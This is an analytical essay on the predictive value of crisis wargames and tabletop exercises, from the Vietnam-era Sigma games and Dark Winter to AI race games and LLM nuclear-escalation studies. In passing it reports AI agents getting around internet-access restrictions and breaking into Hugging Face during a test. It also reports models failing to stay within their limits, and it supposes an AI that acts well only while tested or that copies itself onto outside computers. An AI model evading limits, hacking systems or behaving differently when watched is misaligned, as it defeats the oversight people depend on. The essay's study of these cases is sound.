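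Those models are now old, but newer ones still raise concerns about escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another. They bluffed, reasoned about what the opponent believed and used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of the 21 games. None chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was much more restrained in games with no fixed end than in games with a deadline. This fits the suspicion that the last turn of a game encourages recklessness, though a model may respond to a deadline for different reasons than a person would. No human group played the same game, so the results do not show whether people would have been more careful.

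Models may also treat countries differently. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) found in a benchmark of foreign policy decisions that seven models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A researcher who used such a model to play both sides of an AI race could mistake this bias for a finding about the two governments.

Running more games does not help with any of this. Repeated runs of one model are more like repeated interviews with one person than interviews with many people. As with players in the same group, any correlation between runs reduces the information they provide. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand runs provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and so do a million. Using several models helps a little, but companies train them on much of the same text. A new version may also behave differently from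 the one a researcher tested six months earlier.

Models are more useful for testing the game than for predicting real events. Before inviting people to play, a designer could have several models play under twenty versions of the rules. If delays occurred in nearly every version without a winner and almost none with one, that would be a good reason to spend 160 hours on the same comparison with people. A designer could also check with little effort whether one generous ruling on espionage decides most games.

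The one role that a language model may play better than a person is the AI, because a human player has to guess how such a system would behave, while the model's moves are the behavior of a real one. Those moves are evidence only about that model, in a game, with the instructions it received. A more capable successor might act differently, or might recognize the exercise as a test and behave well until it was over.

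## Games compared with later events, and their use in planning

Green could score his role-plays because he knew how each dispute had ended. Nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has not happened. But related real events soon followed some large exercises about war and disease, and people who run games often cite those exercises. Four of the best known were about Vietnam, smallpox, pandemic flu and a war in the Persian Gulf.

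### The Sigma games on Vietnam

The Joint War Games Agency, an office in the Pentagon, ran a series of political-military games called Sigma from 1962 to 1967. The agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* covers a game from April 1964, in which three teams of about 15 people from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies tried out America's proposed strategies for an escalating conflict in Vietnam. Umpires judged the results without fixed rules. Later that year, senior officers and officials played another game to find out what would happen if the United States escalated the fighting. Kempster (1985) reports in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* that General Earle Wheeler led the team that played North Vietnam.

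According to War on the Rocks, American bombing in the games repeatedly led to a costly quagmire with severe political consequences at home and abroad, even though the scenario, rules and players changed across the series. The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965, and by 1968 it had more than half a million troops in Vietnam and no victory in sight.

This is the most impressive forecast of the four cases. The players reached it in advance and more than once, and it was unwelcome to the government that had paid for the games. But the games were not independent of one another, since the players came from the same small circle of officials and had probably read much of the same intelligence. Some of them may have doubted bombing before they played. Published accounts also focus on what the games got right, which makes it hard to tell what they got wrong.

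There is little evidence that the games changed any major decision. Kempster suggests that President Johnson might have avoided a tragedy by heeding them. This seems optimistic, because officials also dismissed similar warnings from elsewhere. In 1964, RAND researchers briefed John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, on how South Vietnamese people saw the war. According to a Hoover Institution account, he replied that if they were right, the United States was fighting on the wrong side. Even Wheeler, who had played Hanoi's side in a game, went on to support the bombing as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

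### Dark Winter and the spread of smallpox

In June 2001, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and three partners held Dark Winter, a two-day tabletop exercise about a secret smallpox attack on three American cities. Former senator Sam Nunn played the President. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) reports that two weeks into the scenario, 16,000 people in 25 states had smallpox, 1,000 had died and the country was running out of vaccine. The players argued about how much power the federal government had over the states.

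The designers had assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. The attack itself infected about 3,000 people, so without effective control the fourth generation of the disease would contain

3,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 3 million cases.

Other researchers thought ten was far too high. Meltzer and colleagues (2001), in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, concluded that people with smallpox had infected fewer than two others on average in past outbreaks, and used a rate of three in most of their calculations. Gani and Leach (2001), in *Transmission potential of smallpox in contemporary populations*, estimated a rate between 3.5 and 6. With a rate of three, the fourth generation has 81,000 cases, about one thirty-seventh as many as with a rate of ten.

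The designers had based their figure on outbreaks that began when travelers brought smallpox to Europe, particularly in winter. They also pointed out that few Americans were still immune. Ten may have been reasonable for the first weeks of a bad outbreak, before doctors recognize the disease, but it is much less reasonable once they start isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts. The players could not dispute the figure during the exercise, and it determined how hopeless their position became.

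No one has attacked the United States with smallpox since, so the forecast remains untested. Anthrax mailed to journalists and politicians that autumn killed five people, but it does not spread from person to person as smallpox does.

The government later bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American. Dark Winter often gets some of the credit, and its organizers did brief senior officials, but the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, and it placed its largest order in November 2001, just after the anthrax attacks. It then planned to vaccinate up to 500,000 health workers as a precaution, but fewer than 40,000 took part. The vaccine occasionally has serious side effects, so whether the plan was wise depended partly on how fast smallpox spreads. An official who remembered only the exercise would have had too much confidence in the plan.

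### Crimson Contagion and COVID-19

Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises with other federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In the scenario, tourists returning from China brought home a new influenza virus, which the designers expected to make 110 million Americans ill and kill 586,000. Once the real pandemic had begun, Sanger and colleagues (2020) published the department's draft report of October 2019 in the *New York Times* article *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheard*.

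Participants had been unsure which federal agency was in charge. States did not know how to request equipment, officials disagreed about closing schools, and the country could not make enough protective equipment or medicine for itself. All of these problems recurred within months. The Vice President replaced the health secretary as leader of the federal response to COVID-19 in late February 2020, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) took over much of the work in March.

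The exercise was less useful as a guide to the disease. Its designers chose influenza, for which the United States already had antiviral drugs and vaccine factories. They do not seem to have foreseen that faulty government test kits would leave officials unable to tell where the virus was spreading. The official death count was close to the exercise's figure of 586,000 in May 2021, but it later passed 1.1 million.

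The government was doing some work on pandemics. In September 2019 the President signed an order on better influenza vaccines, but the order did not settle who would be in charge. Officials had about three months between the draft report and the first American case. They could have decided who would lead in that time, though they could not have built factories.

### Millennium Challenge 2002 and the refloated fleet

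Millennium Challenge was a $250 million US military exercise with about 13,500 participants, some in the field and others in computer simulations. Joint Forces Command ran it to test new ways of fighting that relied on fast communications and precise strikes. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) gives a detailed history.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing force, which represented a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He expected the Americans to listen to his radio traffic, so he sent orders by motorcycle. When an American fleet approached and demanded his surrender, he attacked first with many missiles and small boats and sank more than a dozen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

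The controllers refloated the fleet and continued because thousands of real troops were waiting to practice later parts of the operation, including a landing. RAND's referees also used to return to an earlier move and try a different sequence. But during the rest of Millennium Challenge, the controllers restricted what Van Riper could do. For example, they made him leave his air defenses exposed and stopped him from attacking aircraft that carried American troops. He gave up command of his side in protest. In its final report, the command conceded that these constraints had scripted the ending and guaranteed an American victory.

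Van Riper's attack exposed a weakness that anyone could examine by asking whether real ships could have stopped that many missiles. The later American victory provided almost no evidence that the new ways of fighting worked, because the organizers had prevented the other side from interfering with those methods.

Later events did little to test either result. Iraq, which the United States invaded the following March, had almost no navy and attempted nothing similar. The US Navy put more effort into defending ships against small boats, but it already had a reason to, because a bomb in a small boat had killed 17 sailors on the USS *Cole* in 2000.

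### Famous matches and forgotten games

These cases are famous because something about them was striking, so they are a poor sample for judging how well games predict events. Suppose organizations run 1,000 crisis games over twenty years, and each game has a 2 percent chance of closely resembling a later crisis by luck alone. About 20 will resemble one. A book about those 20 could make games seem predictive even if they had no predictive value.

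The Johns Hopkins center's large exercises are all public, so the full set can be compared with later events, which is rarely possible. The center and its partners held four between 2001 and 2019. Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm (2005) were about smallpox attacks, and Clade X (2018) was about a virus that terrorists had engineered. Event 201 (October 2019) was about a new coronavirus that spread from animals to people. It became notorious a few months later, when conspiracy theorists claimed that its organizers had known what was coming. Event 201 anticipated the kind of virus that arrived, but the other three exercises depended on an attack that has not happened, so judging the center by Event 201 alone would overstate its foresight.

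Flexible standards make the problem worse because people can call Crimson Contagion a success by pointing to the confusion between agencies or a failure by pointing to the wrong virus, whichever they prefer. Designers could prevent this by writing down before play which features of a scenario they consider predictions and which only set up the story.

Most games leave too few records for outsiders to make such a count. Jacquelyn Schneider told the Hoover Institution that academics have to publish their data so that others can repeat their work, but that this generally doesn't happen in the US Department of Defense. Archives tend to hold detailed records of players' moves only for games in which a stenographer sat with the control team. RAND researchers Averch and Lavin (1964) tried a more systematic comparison in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, which considered how the decisions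 and the escalation of violence in games differed from those in real crises. They had only three gaming experiments of their own, so they could offer informed judgments but hardly any rates.

The bias can also make a game look less accurate than it was. If a game leads a government to prevent the crisis it described, the game looks wrong. RAND's best-known success may partly be an example. In a brochure, RAND credits a 1961 game with the idea for the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline opened in 1963 and may have prevented misunderstandings, but nobody can count them. RAND designs games for clients, so it has an interest in crediting them, and others had the same idea. Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, had publicly called for a hotline in 1960.

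### The AI games and the events of 2026

The AI games are recent, so few of their predictions can be checked yet. One exception is the pace of progress in Intelligence Rising, which its designers deliberately exaggerated. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later judged that this pace had been closer to reality than the one they had expected. They were honest to report this, but it counts against their forecasting.

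The game's designers also underrated start-ups. In 2019 they saw talented researchers gathering at DeepMind, which Alphabet owned, and designed the game around large, established companies. OpenAI and Anthropic then became serious competitors. The designers' broader idea, that a few organizations would hold most of the power, was more accurate, since both start-ups needed large partners to pay for computing power.

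Companies' behavior in the game also somewhat resembles their behavior in 2026. Players in company roles usually urge governments to take safety seriously while racing one another. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky jumps in capability. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition with a similar aim, but no company thought it could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on August 28, according to Fortune (2026).

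But some companies did slow down on their own for a while. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks that summer. In September, the company stopped more of its training after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Reuters (2026) then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given.

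The pauses of 2026 are more like the ones that teams in Intelligence Rising often made before they reached AGI than like the decisions they faced at the end of the game. No team ever delayed at the end because of safety concerns, but by then the teams were about to deploy transformative AI, which more or less decides the future in the game. The OpenAI models are not transformative AI, and a company that postpones an ordinary release can lose customers and still win them back with the next model.

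The game's two-year turns may also hide short delays. A team that waits a turn gives its rivals two years to catch up, while OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks. Designers could test how much this matters by letting teams near the end of the game delay by a month at a time. The events of 2026 refute the claim that companies never delay anything for safety, but they don't show what a company would do if it thought it was about to win.

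RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, published in 2025, correctly anticipated that people might spend days not knowing that an attacker was an AI. In the scenario, officials learn only after a week that AI agents carried out the attack they are investigating. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. The attack began on July 11, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

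Much else was different. No one controlled RAND's fictional agents, which killed people and seized factories. The real agents came from a known company, which moved to contain them, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was being scored. People at companies had to work out what was happening, whereas RAND's scenario centers on a committee of senior officials. The match should also be discounted for the same reason as Event 201's. RAND has published results from at least nine scenarios, counting five in a single report, on subjects from energy to biological threats, and it would be surprising if none of them resembled anything that happened.

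In Intelligence Rising, AI became the deciding issue in an American presidential election in only a few games, and then only at the end. The 2028 election can still test this pattern fairly if "deciding issue" is defined beforehand.

### An argument inside RAND

In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about the value of such games in a series of drafts they sent one another through RAND's internal mail. According to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine republished the whole exchange in *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) because he thought the issues were still relevant.

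Levine doubted that games could produce useful hypotheses, let alone evidence. He thought that players spend so long inside one plausible scenario that it comes to seem probable, and they think less about the futures nobody played. He also complained of "ersatz history", because a scenario that departs far from the present rests on invented events, and of "ersatz people", because the players lack the experience and temperament of the leaders they represent. He warned that if somebody words a game's result so that it can be taken as a confirmed conclusion about policy, people probably will take it that way.

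Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel Prize, defended games by defining them narrowly. He said a game needs at least two groups that make decisions separately, neither knowing what the other plans or knows. This can produce real misunderstandings, bluffs and failed threats, which one analyst cannot produce alone. Analysts cannot list the things that would never occur to them, however careful or imaginative they are, but an opponent may do one of those things.

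He compared the problem to a picture with a face hidden in it. The artist cannot tell how hard the face is to find because they already know where it is, so they have to show the picture to someone else. Similarly, an official who has written a warning to a rival government cannot judge whether the rival will understand it. In a game, the official can test the warning on a team playing the rival, which may misread it.

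Jones answered the complaint about invented history by suggesting that games start from current news and add only future equipment. Quarrels such as those between Israel and its neighbors, or between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, had lasted for years and, he argued, would probably still exist in 1970. He accepted that a game built on them would be imperfect, but thought it better than some other ways to plan, such as preparing to fight the last war again. Both quarrels continued, and both led to wars within ten years.

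Schelling seems right that a game's ability to surprise its players is a reason to play it. Defenders of games sometimes want to conclude more from this, but a surprise in a game does not mean the same thing is likely to happen in reality. Levine's main objections concern what people do with the surprise afterwards, so the two positions are compatible if players treat whatever comes up as a question to investigate.

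His definition also excludes much of what people now call games. RAND's crisis meetings do not fit it, because the only opponent follows a script. Van Riper's attack and the espionage between teams in Intelligence Rising do fit.

RAND uses roughly Jones's method for its AI exercises, but the method works less well for AI than it did for the Cold War. Planners in 1964 had a fair idea of what the aircraft of 1970 would do, but people disagree about what future AI systems will do. Cold War crises were also easier to game. As *Crisis Games and RAND* points out, two superpowers mattered much more than any other state, so a control team could handle the rest, and the danger was so great and time so short that top leaders made the decisions themselves. In an AI crisis, a few engineers at a company might make the important decisions before any government knew there was a crisis.

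### What a planner can use

The historical cases suggest that planners can use a game's results when they can check them by other means. For example, if officials in an exercise argue about who is in charge, a lawyer can read the relevant laws afterward and find out whether the law is unclear or the officials had forgotten it.

Suppose a government runs a tabletop exercise about the company from the start of this reference, whose AI system has copied itself onto outside computers. The facilitator asks who can order network operators to cut off those machines, and two ministries each say they can. When someone suggests telephoning the operators, the participants discover that nobody has their numbers and that the telephones run over the same network. The government would want to know about all three problems before an ordinary cyberattack, whether or not an AI system ever escapes.

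| What happens in a game | What a planner can do with it | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Two agencies both claim authority | Read the law and settle the question in writing | That they would quarrel in a real crisis |
| A plan fails because it needs equipment nobody has | Check the stockpile and suppliers | That the equipment would have prevented the disaster |
| The opponent makes a move nobody expected | Study whether the move is feasible | That a real opponent is likely to make it |
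| A treaty holds until the end | Look for the assumption that made it hold | That a real treaty would hold |
| Eight of ten games end in war | Ask what the eight had in common | That the chance of war is 80 percent |

Games are better at finding flaws in plans than at confirming that plans work. A single failure is enough to reveal a flaw if planners can see why it happened, as they could with Van Riper's missiles. Success means only that the players and facilitator did not find a flaw in the time they had, which is some reassurance if the opponents were capable and tried hard, but almost none if the opponent's moves were scripted.

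A planner also has to choose the kind of game before inviting anyone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Bartels's four kinds of policy game, which are used to draw out what experts believe about a problem, vary conditions to see how decisions change, look for new options, or judge players against a standard. Varying conditions requires repeated games under controlled rules, whereas looking for options works best if players can try anything, so an organizer who tries to do both in one afternoon will probably achieve neither. Intelligence Rising is mainly for teaching, so many criticisms of its value as evidence are about using it for something other than its main purpose.

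RAND's *Infinite Potential* recommended better coordination between federal and state officials after the games about a Chinese influence campaign. A state emergency manager can check within a week whether coordination is weak by finding out whom she would call about a suspected AI incident and whether anyone answers. The games are not evidence that such a campaign is likely, because the designers put it in the scenario.

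Finding a gap is much easier than closing it. In July 2004, FEMA paid for a five-day exercise about a hurricane that floods New Orleans. Participants foresaw that many people without cars would be trapped, and they began writing plans for this. The plans were unfinished when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. Such an exercise is therefore most useful when it produces a list of gaps with a responsible person and a deadline for each, and when someone has the authority to check progress at the deadline.

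### Organizers' interests

Joint Forces Command had developed the ideas that Millennium Challenge was supposed to test, and its own people ruled on the results. Wargamers call the people who make such rulings a white cell. They use one when they want players to trust the rulings as objective, which works only if the white cell does not care who wins.

The organizers of AI games have interests as well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that 22 of the Intelligence Rising games they reviewed were paid workshops, and they recruit new facilitators through their own professional networks. RAND paid for its five-scenario series partly with gifts from donors such as Good Ventures, Longview and Founders Pledge, which also support other work on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, and it used its own money for the games on influence campaigns. There is no sign that these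 organizers misreported anything. But a team that thinks AI is dangerous, and has supporters who agree, may be slow to ask why its games keep ending badly.

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by Axios on October 9, Curi (2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately "gaming out" a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They expected the event to be a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios in exercises, and that it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

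It is unclear how much of this involves games in any strict sense. Curi mentions attempts to imagine the worst case and says the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives know regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. They assume the Democrats will do well in the midterms and will try to shut AI down quickly, but that economic dependence on AI and the free availability of many models will make this difficult.

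Preparing for a disaster is sensible, and a company that practices may respond faster and do less harm. But these exercises seem to be at least as much about protecting the industry after a disaster as about preventing one. A company could use an exercise to learn which arguments will persuade a frightened senator, and the public would gain nothing. If the companies also found technical weaknesses, such as having no quick way to shut down a group of agents, other companies and the government would need to know.

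Many insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. Imagining an event tends to make it seem more likely, and these insiders imagine this one as part of their work. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* repeats the forecast but adds no independent evidence for it. It also quotes Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, who called a warning by Anthropic's chief executive about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet "far-fetched". The insiders' forecast can be checked by October 2027, when its deadline passes.

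AI companies may have reason to exaggerate danger, since it can make their products seem powerful, but they also have reasons to play it down. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that warnings help companies raise money by suggesting that only a few of them can build AI safely. But it adds that the warnings put off consumers, and it cites a poll in which only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively. Fortune notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them reasons to sound responsible and also reasons not to alarm investors. Knowing that a company has these conflicting interests is therefore not enough to correct its forecast.

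A company can run an exercise with the government instead of keeping it internal. In June 2024, a US government cybersecurity group held a four-hour tabletop exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia on an AI security incident, with more than 50 experts. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the exercise examined how companies and the government could share information about current threats. The officials did not reveal what the incident was, which is standard practice and may be necessary when a scenario describes a real weakness.

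Secret exercises can still be scored later. Before an exercise, a company could give its scenario, assumptions and forecasts to an outside body such as a university, which would publish them after two years with any dangerous details removed. The company would have to submit every exercise, including dull ones and those that went badly, or the published set would have the same bias as the famous cases.
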